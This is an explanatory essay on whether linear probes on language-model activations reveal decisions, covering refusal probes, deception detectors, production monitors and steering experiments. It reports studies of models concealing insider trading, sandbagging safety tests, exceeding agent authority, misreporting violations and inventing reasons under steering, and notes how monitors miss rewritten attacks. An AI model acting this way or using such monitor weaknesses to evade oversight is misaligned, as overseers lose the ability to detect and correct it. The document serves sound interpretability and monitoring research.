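# When a linear probe reading should count as what a language model decided

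## What a probe measures and what could count as a decision

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a neural network's internal activity as input. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what the successive layers of a network contribute. Researchers now train them on large language models to predict whether a model will refuse a request, call an outside tool or settle on a particular answer.

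Researchers often describe probe results as decisions. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), for instance, reports that a linear probe "successfully decodes tool-calling decisions", in some cases before the model produces any reasoning. But a probe can score very well even when the model has not made a decision. Whether it is fair to call a reading a decision depends on what information the probe was given and at what point in the model's processing it took the reading.

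### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. With greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token. With sampling, it draws one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens.

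Between input and output the sequence passes through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has its own list of numbers, the activation (many papers call it the hidden state). A layer updates the list by adding to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the update, slightly simplified, as

h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ − 1) + attention output + MLP output.

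The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small network, transforms each token's activation separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the most recent token's activation by a matrix to get a score for each possible next token.

Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, and each of its activations holds 3,584 numbers. A prompt of 50 tokens produces 1,400 activations, and a probe normally takes one of them as input, so the researcher has to choose a layer and a token. The choice of token limits what the result can mean. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can act or abstain, separates activations from before, during and after the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). If a probe reading from the end of the reasoning matches the reasons the model gave, that proves little, because the activation may contain information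 copied from the text just before it.

### Training a probe on refusals

Suppose a user asks a model for help reading a partner's private messages. The model may refuse or help. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes on cases like this for seven open models. They wanted refusals to stay stable at high sampling temperatures.

The researchers ran 1,000 prompts, half harmful and half benign, through each model. They saved the activation at the last token of the prompt, after the model had processed the whole request but before it had written anything. They also generated a reply to every prompt with greedy decoding. A separate classifier, WildGuard, labeled each reply 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. The models stayed fixed throughout.

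Next comes the fit, by logistic regression. The probe has one weight for each number in the activation, plus an offset b. For an activation h it computes

s = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ converts the sum into the reading s, which lies between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 3 gives 0.95. Fitting adjusts w and b to make the log loss small. The loss is −log s for a prompt the model refused and −log(1 − s) for one it did not, so it is largest when s is close to the wrong end of the range.

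For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe has 3,585 adjustable numbers and only 1,000 training examples, so it can fit almost any labels, including random ones. To guard against this, Howard and colleagues penalized large weights, and some researchers add control tasks, in which they refit the probe to random labels for comparison. The most important check is to test the probe on prompts from outside the training set. If it still recovers the property there, the property is decodable.

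The usual test score is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher reading than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Howard and colleagues obtained scores between 0.992 and 0.996 for all seven models on 500 further prompts. They also used these prompts to choose the layer, which inflates the scores slightly, but the separation is clearly very good.

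AUROC measures only how well the readings rank refusals above non-refusals. It does not provide a cut-off or guarantee that the model refuses nine in ten prompts with a reading of 0.9. Howard and colleagues therefore had to set thresholds separately to act on the readings. For Qwen2.5-7B, they treated readings up to about 0.21 as confident non-refusals and readings of 0.97 or higher as refusals, and they checked the reply's first words for readings in between. Of the 500 prompts, 271 fell below the lower threshold, and the model refused one of them.

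### Directions, and three ways to intervene

The weights w also define a direction in activation space, the one along which the reading rises fastest. Another direction, the mean difference, requires no fitting. It is the average activation for prompts the model refused minus the average for prompts it answered. The dot product of an activation with the mean difference can also serve as a reading.

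The mean difference and logistic regression can produce very different directions. The mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the groups, including their topics, whereas logistic regression is fitted to separate individual cases. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared the two on Qwen3-1.7B, using questions that the model had either declined to answer or answered incorrectly. The angle between the directions was 63 degrees, where 0 would mean identical and 90 unrelated. A description of "the refusal direction" is therefore incomplete unless it states which method was used to find it.

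A probe only observes. Three kinds of experiment change the activation while the model runs.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. If the model then refuses requests it used to answer, the direction has some influence on refusal. However, the best direction for steering need not be the best one for reading.

Erasure removes the component of an activation h that lies along a probe's weights w. The new activation is h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w, and the probe then gives the same reading for every prompt. If refusals disappear, they depended on something along that direction. If they persist, the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

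Patching replaces an activation with one from another run or another position. For example, a researcher might take an activation from a run where the model refuses a request and insert it into a run on a harmless request. If the model then refused the harmless request, that would show that the inserted activation is enough to cause a refusal.

### Four things a reading may track

Suppose the probe outputs 0.97 for the request about the partner's messages, and the model refuses. At least four different facts could explain that reading.

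The activation may register that the request is harmful, which overlaps with refusal but is a different property. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports how Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, responded to 11,000 prompts. The model refused 32% of the prompts overall, but it failed to refuse 37.3% of the harmful ones and refused 1.2% of the harmless ones. These rates imply that about half the prompts were harmful. A probe that detected harm perfectly, and nothing else, would therefore predict refusal with an AUROC of about 0.85.

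The same arithmetic can also count in a probe's favour. In a test set from the source that Howard and colleagues used for training, 1,000 of the 2,000 prompts were harmful, and Qwen2.5-7B refused 816 prompts in total. Even if every refused prompt was harmful, a detector that only labelled prompts as harmful or harmless could score at most about 0.92. Their probe scored 0.993 on a smaller sample of the same mix, which suggests that it detects something more, though that could still be how harmful the request is.

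A reading may instead track a leaning, a state that makes refusal more likely but that later computation can still reverse. Neuroscientists encountered this possibility first. In *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, a decoder that read the activity of many neurons usually showed a rapid, steady choice, but on some trials the neural state first matched one option and then switched to the one the monkey took. A language model that reasons in writing before it replies could similarly lean towards refusal at first and then help.

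Commitment is the point after which further reasoning no longer changes which action follows. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* tests for this in animals by identifying a candidate moment of commitment from neural recordings, then checking that later evidence has minimal effect on the animal's choice. The equivalent test for a model would be to alter or resample the rest of its reasoning and check whether it still refuses. Being able to read an answer early is much weaker evidence of commitment. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) points out that being able to do so does not even imply that the model's own output step currently favours that answer.

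Finally, the probe may pick up the words the model is about to write. Of 91 greedy refusals by Qwen2.5-7B to harmful requests in the JailbreakBench test set, 87 begin "I'm sorry, but I", so predicting a refusal is nearly the same task as predicting an apology. Howard and colleagues argue that the refusal signal comes before its wording, since "sorry" becomes the model's top prediction only at layer 22 or 23. But the probe they selected for that model also reads layer 22, so these figures alone don't show which comes first.

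Kazei found a case where replies opened like refusals but went on to give an answer. Nearly all the refusals in that data start with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the ten tokens that the probe's direction promotes most are all versions of "as". Steering along the direction at a moderate strength made 97% of the replies to 30 items the model had previously answered wrongly open in refusal style, but only 30% ended as refusals. The others gave an answer.

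Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested directly for this confusion in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. Their models reasoned in writing about puzzles with several candidate answers. At the token just before the text first names a wrong candidate, they fitted two readers of the same type (slightly richer than a linear probe), one for the candidate about to appear and one for the final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the reader for the upcoming candidate was right 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%), while the reader for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time (chance was 18.6%). One token before the conclusion names the final answer, a reader for that answer reaches 85.7%, so someone who tested only there could have reported a decision.

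The result does not hold in every setting. With Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice exam questions, a different reader recovered the final answer at 63 percentage points above its baseline, compared with 23 points for the next option the text would mention. The task, model and reader all changed, so Han and colleagues cannot tell which change reversed the order. For any new probe, researchers still have to check whether the upcoming words explain its readings.

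### The label sets the target

Logistic regression finds whatever in the activations best predicts the labels, so the labels determine which of the four targets the probe is trained to detect.

| What the reading may track | Label that aims at it | Case that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| The harmfulness of the request | A judge's verdict on the request alone | A harmful request that the model answers |
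| A leaning towards refusal | The share of sampled replies that refuse | A request the model refuses in 7 of 10 runs |
| A commitment to refuse | Whether the model still refuses after researchers resample the rest of its reasoning | Reasoning that starts towards refusal and ends in help |
| The words the model is about to write | The next few words of the reply | A reply that opens with an apology and then helps |

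Probes trained on the same activations with different labels can lead to very different conclusions about what a model "knew". *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes two probes on activations from just after a model has answered a question. One was trained to predict whether the answer was correct, and the other whether the model would later stand by it or abstain. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, correctness explained 3% of the variation in the first probe's output. After accounting for correctness, the later choice explained 58% of the variation in the second probe's output.

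A label may not isolate the property it is meant to capture. If the model refuses every harmful prompt in the training set and answers every harmless one, the labels for "harmful" and "refused" are identical, and more data of that kind cannot separate them. The third column of the table lists the cases a training or test set needs.

Howard and colleagues found a related failure when they tested a probe that another group had designed to flag harmful requests. On JailbreakBench, it flagged between 61% and 77% of the requests that the models answered. For Qwen2.5-7B, roughly nine in ten of those answered requests were benign requests that the benchmark pairs with harmful ones, so the probe was measuring something broader than harm.

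### What a reading before the first word cannot show

Suppose the model refuses the request about the partner's messages in 7 of 10 runs sampled at a fixed temperature. All ten runs start from the same prompt, and processing it involves no random sampling, so the activation at the prompt's last token is the same in every run. Any probe, linear or otherwise, therefore gives the same reading all ten times. The runs diverge only once the software starts sampling tokens, so no reading taken before then can identify the three in which the model will help.

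The best available reading is 0.7, which expresses the model's tendency to refuse. Its average log loss on these ten runs is 0.61, while a reading of 0.99 has a loss of 1.39 because log loss heavily penalizes the three confident misses. A yes-or-no forecast of "refuse" is right seven times, and no forecast made from that position does better. The AUROC among the ten runs is exactly 0.5, since they all get the same reading.

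This is consistent with an AUROC above 0.99 across prompts, because most prompts are not close calls. Howard and colleagues also took their labels from greedy replies, which involve no random sampling. If the model refuses a request in 70% of samples, its greedy reply may well be labeled a refusal, and their probe can then correctly give the request 0.97. That number expresses confidence that the greedy reply is a refusal, not a 97% chance that the next sampled reply will be one.

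Close calls are common enough to matter. Depending on the model, 3% to 17% of the prompts that the seven models refused under greedy decoding got at least one non-refusal in ten samples at temperature 1. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models 876 harmful requests, with five random seeds at each temperature. At temperature 1, the verdict (refuse, partly comply or comply) changed between seeds for 13% to 24% of the requests. One request for a copyrighted passage got 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones in 20 runs across four temperatures.

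Larsen also saw verdicts change for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0, where the software draws nothing at random, and attributes this to rounding differences on the graphics chips and noise in the judging. Repeated runs of the same request should therefore produce identical activations in principle but only approximately identical ones on real hardware, though these rounding differences should not count as the model's choice.

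Activations from the prompt can be used to predict how much a model's answers will vary. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) sampled four answers to each of 500,000 prompts and trained networks to predict the distribution of the answers' activations from the prompt's activations alone. The better of two such networks ranked new prompts from the same source by how much their answers would vary, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with the actual variation. When they tested probes on individual answers, a probe given only the prompt's activations had to score all four answers the same, because its input was identical for each.

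Later readings avoid the limit because the runs contain different text by then. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found that a single token sometimes took GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, from low to high confidence in a final answer. But by the time of a later reading, part of the evidence is in the text itself, so someone who only reads the text so far might predict the ending as well as the probe does.

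### A working definition, and three views

From here on, a decision means a state that settles, or nearly settles, which action follows, and through which that action comes about. The first condition rules out the 7-in-10 case, where the state before the first token is only a leaning. The second rules out states that only accompany the action. An activation could register harm and predict refusal perfectly without playing any part in producing the refusal. The definition includes "nearly" because sampling leaves a small chance of almost any reply, and there is no natural threshold for how small that chance must be.

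Views differ on how much of this a probe reading must show. On one view, a reading counts as a decision when it predicts what the model does later. On another, it counts when changing the representation that the probe reads changes what the model does. On a third, a probe shows only that information is present, and calling it a decision requires separate evidence.

Monitoring may require only prediction. A probe that gives a warning before harmful replies is useful whatever it measures, provided it keeps working on new requests. An audit depends more on how the reading is interpreted, because an auditor who reports that a model never decided to deceive is treating a low reading as proof that no such decision occurred. Barez and colleagues accept probes for triage and for finding sensitive information inside a model, but consider it inappropriate to judge a model's alignment or safety from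 probe results.

Claims about a model's honesty are especially vulnerable to mistaking a probe reading for a decision. If a model had already decided to refuse before it wrote any reasoning, then the paragraph in which it weighs the request is a rationalisation. But if the probe detected only a leaning, or the harmfulness of the request, the reasoning in that paragraph may have determined whether the model refused.

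## The view that a reading counts when it predicts behaviour

People who build monitors for AI systems mostly hold the predictive view in practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring prevents harm by detecting concerning behaviour and triggering automated safeguards or human review. Neither response depends on why the warning works. Sailors were likewise right to trust a falling barometer as a warning of storms, even though it doesn't cause them.

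On this view, a probe's readings must predict what the model does in new cases. They must also provide information that the visible text does not, since otherwise a reviewer could read the transcript instead.

The argument is stronger now that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's was. Monitors that read only text may therefore miss more. A probe instead reads activations, which the model computes whether or not it writes anything, so it adds very little computation.

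### Detecting deception in Llama-3.3-70B

The best-known evidence comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research. They trained probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using two simple datasets. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other consisted of responses to role-playing scenarios.

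They then tested the probes in more realistic settings. In one, the model acts as a trading agent that has used inside information and conceals this from its manager. In another, it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the test set. With the threshold set to give a 1% false alarm rate on chat unrelated to deception, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

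*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also tested mean differences and sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features. It reports that logistic regression did best at telling deceptive responses from unrelated transcripts, while the methods performed about equally well at telling them from honest responses.

The important result for the predictive view is that a probe trained only on simple exercises flagged concealment in a task outside its training data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the performance was insufficient as a robust defence against deception. They also measured the false-alarm rate on unrelated chat, which probably triggers fewer false alarms than honest answers about trading or safety tests would. Researchers dispute whether the labels in such datasets capture real deception.

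The scores also don't automatically carry over to other models. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) used the same role-playing data with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its baseline probe scored only 0.706 on a version of the insider-trading test and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance.

### How many alarms are real

Even a probe that catches 95% of deceptive responses can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a model gives 100,000 responses, one in 1,000 is deceptive, and the probe wrongly flags 1% of honest responses. The probe catches 95 of the 100 deceptive responses but also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so 95 of its 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are correct.

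In general, if a fraction p of responses is deceptive, the probe catches a fraction r of those, and it flags a fraction f of the honest ones, then

share of alarms that are real = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

The table keeps r at 95% and varies the other two quantities.

| Deceptive responses | Real alarms when f is 1% | Real alarms when f is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% |
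| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% |

In practice r falls as the threshold gets stricter, sometimes steeply. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a linear probe for falsification by tool-using agents. Its AUROC was 0.979, within the range that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues obtained. The probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, but a monitor has to use a strict one.

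The false-alarm rate in *AgentDecept* is also per turn, and an agent may take many turns. If false alarms at different turns were independent, an honest run of 20 turns would have an 18% chance of triggering at least one.

A probe can be very useful even if only 9% of its alarms are real. In the example above, reviewers would read 1,094 responses instead of 100,000 and find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. But a single alarm is poor grounds for concluding that a response is deceptive.

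How reliable a low reading is also depends on the base rate. Of the 98,906 responses without an alarm, five are deceptive, or about 1 in 20,000. That share is so small mostly because deception is rare. If an auditor built a test in which the model deceived half the time, about 1 in 21 responses without an alarm would be deceptive, even if the probe's error rates stayed the same.

### Probes in working monitors

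Google has put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind this at Google DeepMind, which aimed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers set thresholds using a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. They chose this weighting because real attacks are very rare and the system should almost never flag an ordinary request.

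The standard linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. It averages its scores over all tokens, so a harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 makes up only one part in 9,000 of the average. Using the maximum of a moving average instead cut the misses on long attacks to 2%, but it also flagged 14% of long ordinary prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

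Kramár and colleagues selected a small non-linear network as their probe. It computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and outputs the highest average. Although they trained it only on shorter prompts, it missed just 3% of the long attacks and flagged about 1% of long ordinary prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

They also combined the probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified only the prompts whose probe scores were neither very high nor very low. With about 8% of prompts sent to Gemini, the combination had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, though the error bars are wide. The selected probe was still vulnerable to deliberate evasion, missing 42% of attacks in an automated red-teaming set in which another model had rewritten harmful requests.

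This is a practical success, but the probe predicts whether a request is harmful rather than how Gemini will respond. Experts labelled the short attack prompts, and the probe reads only the user's input. The reading would be the same whether Gemini refused a flagged request or complied with it.

Lindsey reports that some of Anthropic's production monitors are now based on tools that translate activations into text, but that the interpretability team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One language model describes an activation in text, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. The two models train together to make the reconstruction accurate.

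Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model apparently believed, without saying so, that it was being evaluated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with independent methods, so the results are little evidence of how far a company could rely on a linear probe alone.

### Whether the probe beats the text

If an agent writes that it will delete some backups without permission, a probe that reads the next activation may predict the deletion very well, but so would anyone who had read the sentence. To show that activations add information, researchers need to compare the probe with a predictor that sees only the text up to the same point.

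Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, made this comparison at several moments. They gave agents pairs of tasks that differed in one fact, such as a line of policy, which determined whether a critical action was authorised. They compared readings only within the same model and task template, so a probe could not score well just by recognising the kind of task. They tested the probe against a classifier trained on the words the agent had seen and written, and against a language model that read the agent's reasoning.

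Just after the agent read the decisive fact, the probe predicted a later violation with an AUROC of only 0.580, which was 0.034 above the word classifier and 0.065 above the language model. Two actions before the violation, prediction from text was better than the probe by 0.05. Once the agent had finished reasoning and was about to call the tool, the probe reached 0.941, but it had no clear advantage over the word classifier and scored 0.022 below the language model. The activations held extra information mainly just after the agent read the fact, when neither the probe nor the text predicted violations well.

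The researchers also tested how well probes could predict whether an agent that had already broken the rules would misreport it. When agents were pressured to keep permissions out of their reasoning, an ensemble of probes scored 0.88, against 0.65 for the language model reading the reasoning. Without that pressure, the word classifier scored 0.76 and the probes 0.67. This is perhaps the best argument for monitoring activations, because the advantage of probes may be largest when the text is least informative.

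Other comparisons depend heavily on which text reader the researchers chose. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) used probes to stop agents early when a run was likely to fail. On a shopping task with Qwen3-1.7B, the probe produced savings of 41.6%, compared with 9.9% for a monitor that used simple features of the agent's behaviour. Adding those features to the probe did not improve its results. But the features were deliberately chosen to need little computation, and a language model reading the full transcript might have done much better.

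*Would this change your answer?* (2026) had language models such as Claude Opus 4.8 predict how edits to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Giving the predictor any of three activation-based tools as well as the transcript did not improve its predictions, and the result was qualitatively the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus. These tools were not ordinary linear probes, so the finding doesn't rule out a benefit from probes trained for one behaviour.

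Timing can also make the comparison unfair. In *Why2Speak*, probes beat a classifier trained on the prompt's words by a modest margin before the model reasoned and by a substantial one afterwards. By then the activations also reflected the model's written reasoning, which the classifier was not given. The gain suggests that useful information appears during reasoning, but someone reading that reasoning might have found it too.

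Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, avoided comparing different kinds of reader. Their models chose between two answers after receiving a hint, and a monitor had to predict whether the answer would have been different without the hint. The monitor was a set of small trained additions to the model, which is more flexible than a linear probe.

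One version of the monitor used activations from the original run. Control versions used activations from the same model as it reprocessed the conversation with different formatting, with an added system prompt or in paraphrase. On judgements about whether people had behaved badly, the original activations gave AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 across four models. The controls that kept the exact wording reached 0.95 to 0.97, and the paraphrased controls reached 0.87 to 0.91. Across all the tests, the original run's advantage over the best control was at most 0.014.

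The average lead was small, but monitors with the original activations often had a noticeably larger lead in cases where paraphrasing changed whether the hint had made a difference. The original activations also helped when the monitor had to predict the effect of a hint that the model had not yet seen. Reprocessing the text with the same model therefore recovers most of the predictive information in the original computation, but not all of it.

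### From a forecast to a decision

The controls in Oldfield and colleagues' experiment also show a limit of the predictive view. The activations in these controls came from rereading a finished conversation, so they had no part in producing the original answer. They still predicted very well whether the hint had changed that answer.

*AgentDecept* is an even clearer case because Gemini produced the agent runs, but the probe read activations from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. An AUROC of 0.979 can make the probe a good detector of falsification, but its readings of GLM-4.7-Flash can't count as Gemini's decision to falsify.

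We distinguish forecasts from decisions in people too, even though we infer their decisions from what they do, as someone who holds the predictive view could point out. An insurer may use age and mileage to predict accurately that a driver will have an accident, without supposing that the driver has decided to have one. A probe's forecasts can also become unreliable when developers train a model against the probe, because this can break the correlation behind them.

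A reading supports the claim that a model decided to act only if it comes from that model before the action. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average their probe's scores over the response, so the reading includes the lie itself and cannot show whether the model had decided to lie before it began to write. The early readings in *The Agent Knew* come before the action, but their AUROC of 0.580 is weak evidence that the model was even leaning towards it.

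The state must also nearly determine the outcome, which researchers can test by resampling the rest of the run. Even if the action almost always follows, the state that the probe reads might not cause it. To find out, researchers have to change that state and see whether the action changes.

Suppose that 93 of 100 new runs with probe readings above a threshold end in an unauthorised action. A researcher can then say that another run of the same kind with a reading above the threshold will probably end that way too. Saying that the agent decided to exceed its authority adds a claim about how the action comes about, which the researcher has not tested with those 100 runs.

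## The view that a reading counts when changing it changes behaviour

On the causal view, an internal state is a decision if the action depends on it. To test this for the agent that exceeds its authority, a researcher would change the state that the probe reads, leave everything else alone and let the run continue. If the agent now stays within its authority, the unauthorised action depended on what the researcher changed.

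This view matches how we talk about people. If we say a woman stayed at home because she had decided to, we imply she would have gone out if she had decided otherwise. The barometer fails this test, since turning its needle by hand doesn't bring on a storm. The probe in *AgentDecept* also fails, because no change to GLM-4.7-Flash's activations could alter what Gemini had already done.

Causal knowledge is also more useful to a developer, who can then try to change the state as well as respond to a warning.

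### Why philosophers require use

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three criteria for saying that a model represents a property of its input. The first is that the activations carry information about the property, and this is the only one a successful probe establishes. The other two are that the model uses that information to perform its task and that the activations can misrepresent the property.

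Harding requires use because representations are supposed to explain what a system does, and information that no later computation uses can't explain its behaviour. If a model picks the right verb form because it represents the subject as singular, removing that information should make it do worse.

Models sometimes carry information without acting on it. According to *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probes on six models predicted whether a request needed a tool before the models wrote anything, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96. When Llama-3.1-8B had to reason before acting, its tool-calling score fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, but the probe's AUROC stayed above 0.9.

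Harding proposes testing whether a model uses information about a property by removing that information from an activation, leaving the rest unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse. Suppose that BERT, an older language model from Google, has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". It correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". A researcher then removes the information about which nouns are singular, and BERT rates the two verbs about equally. This suggests that BERT was using the information, unless the edit also disrupted its analysis of the sentence's grammar, which might explain the failure instead.

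Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give roughly the same readings before and after the edit, and suggests random edits of the same size as a baseline. The edit must also remove the information in every form that later layers could plausibly read. Otherwise the output may stay the same even though the model uses the information. Experiments can only approximate these conditions, so Harding accepts that representation comes in degrees.

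Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when an internal state is enough like a belief to be called one. They want it to be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and also to be used by the model, because beliefs guide action on standard accounts. Their earlier experiments show why accuracy isn't enough. Another group's probes for truth scored over 80% on common facts, but fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences. The probes had found something that merely correlated with truth in the original data.

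In their example of use, a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. A researcher shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein point out that it is hard to test whether a model uses a belief, because the belief's effect depends on what the model is trying to do. An honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from true beliefs but behave quite differently. Decisions are easier to test, since a decision to call a tool should lead to a tool call whatever the model's other aims.

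But a decision, unlike a belief, must also settle, or nearly settle, which action follows. Almost anything the model reads in the prompt can influence the action. For example, a model that calls a weather service uses the name of the user's city, and changing the city might change whether it makes the call, but nobody would say that the city was the decision.

Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that claims about representation then become less general and so less explanatory. The restriction seems right for decisions, because a state might determine whether a model calls a tool when the model answers immediately but not when it reasons first.

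### One direction for refusal

The best-known causal result comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction that controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones.

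On the causal view, this is very strong evidence, because refusal both depended on the direction and followed from it. But the evidence doesn't show what the direction represents. If a model refuses whatever it classifies as harmful, a direction for harmfulness could produce the same results.

### Tool choices before the first word of reasoning

Esakkiraja and colleagues used steering to study whether a reasoning model chooses an action before it starts to reason. They tested two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests. In one, When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for more information or say that the tools can't help. The other, built from the BFCL benchmark, mixes simple tool requests with requests that none of the available tools fit.

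A logistic regression probe read the activation just before the first reasoning token and predicted whether the model would call a tool. Its AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Probes did worse about 5% of the way through the reasoning, but their scores were close to perfect by the end. The first and last readings predicted the same action more than 80% of the time.

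The researchers steered with the mean difference between runs with and without a tool call, adding multiples of it to induce calls and subtracting them to suppress calls. Each condition had 100 held-out examples in which the unsteered model had done the opposite. The table gives the share that flipped at the highest strength. GLM-Z1-9B can't run without reasoning in their setup.

| Model and benchmark | Suppressed, reasoning on | Induced, reasoning on | Suppressed, reasoning off | Induced, reasoning off |
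|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% | – | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% | – | – |

In a control test, steering with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions in any model or benchmark. Random variation between runs should have flipped some decisions in the control too, so it is unlikely to explain the flips in the table.

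The reasoning often justified the new action. In one example, the user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available function sets the volume. Without steering, the model explains that it can't play music, but with steering, it reasons its way to setting the volume to 100.

Two language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified how the reasoning had changed. Of the 161 induced tool calls on which they agreed, 156 had reasoning that contained either invented facts or intentions supporting the call, or an acknowledged obstacle that was dismissed on weak grounds. Of the 88 suppressed calls on which they agreed, 61 involved much longer hedging or a change of direction partway through, and only 4 involved invented support.

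### What the tool-call flips establish

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that models can encode action choices before they deliberate, and that these choices can be influenced causally. The probe supports the claim about encoding, at least in the sense that it can decode the eventual action early. The steering results are much weaker evidence that the early state is a decision.

One problem is that the researchers read along one direction, found by logistic regression, but steered along another, the mean difference. They therefore never tested how directly changing the probe's reading affects behaviour.

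A bigger problem is that they computed the vector from activations just before the reasoning but added it throughout the prompt and everything the model then wrote. In the runs where steering suppressed Qwen3-4B's tool calls on When2Call, the reasoning averaged 741 tokens, and the vector was added at every one of them. It could have changed the action by changing the reasoning, or by acting directly on the choice at the end. Either way, the action could flip even if the model had not decided anything before it began reasoning.

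The comparison with reasoning turned off supports this worry. Turning reasoning on at least roughly doubled the flip rate for Qwen3-4B in three of four conditions. It should have made little difference if the model had settled the choice before it reasoned. Runs with reasoning contain many more steered tokens, and the model may start from a different state in the two modes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Still, the simplest explanation is that many of the flips happen during the reasoning.

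Steering can lead a model to invent reasons for a bad tool call, but the transcript would look much the same whether those reasons produced the call or only accompanied it. Reasoning might also play a different part when the model isn't being constantly steered towards one answer.

The vector was also very large. If μ₊ is the average activation before a tool call, μ₋ the average before no call and v the difference between them, then

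μ₋ + v = μ₊, but μ₋ + 12v = μ₊ + 11v.

Adding v once turns a typical no-call activation into a typical call activation. Adding it 12 times, the highest strength in most conditions, overshoots the typical call activation by 11 times the gap between the classes. For GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where activations are larger, the highest strength was 30. Few if any natural activations probably lie that far out, so the model's response may reveal little about how it normally chooses. With reasoning on, a strength of 4 flipped between 6% and 16% of Qwen3-4B's decisions.

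Stronger steering didn't always flip more decisions, either. Attempts to suppress GLM-Z1-9B's calls on When2Call flipped 10% at strength 4, 9% at strength 8 and 11% at strength 12. If the direction carried the decision, tripling the strength should probably have made more difference.

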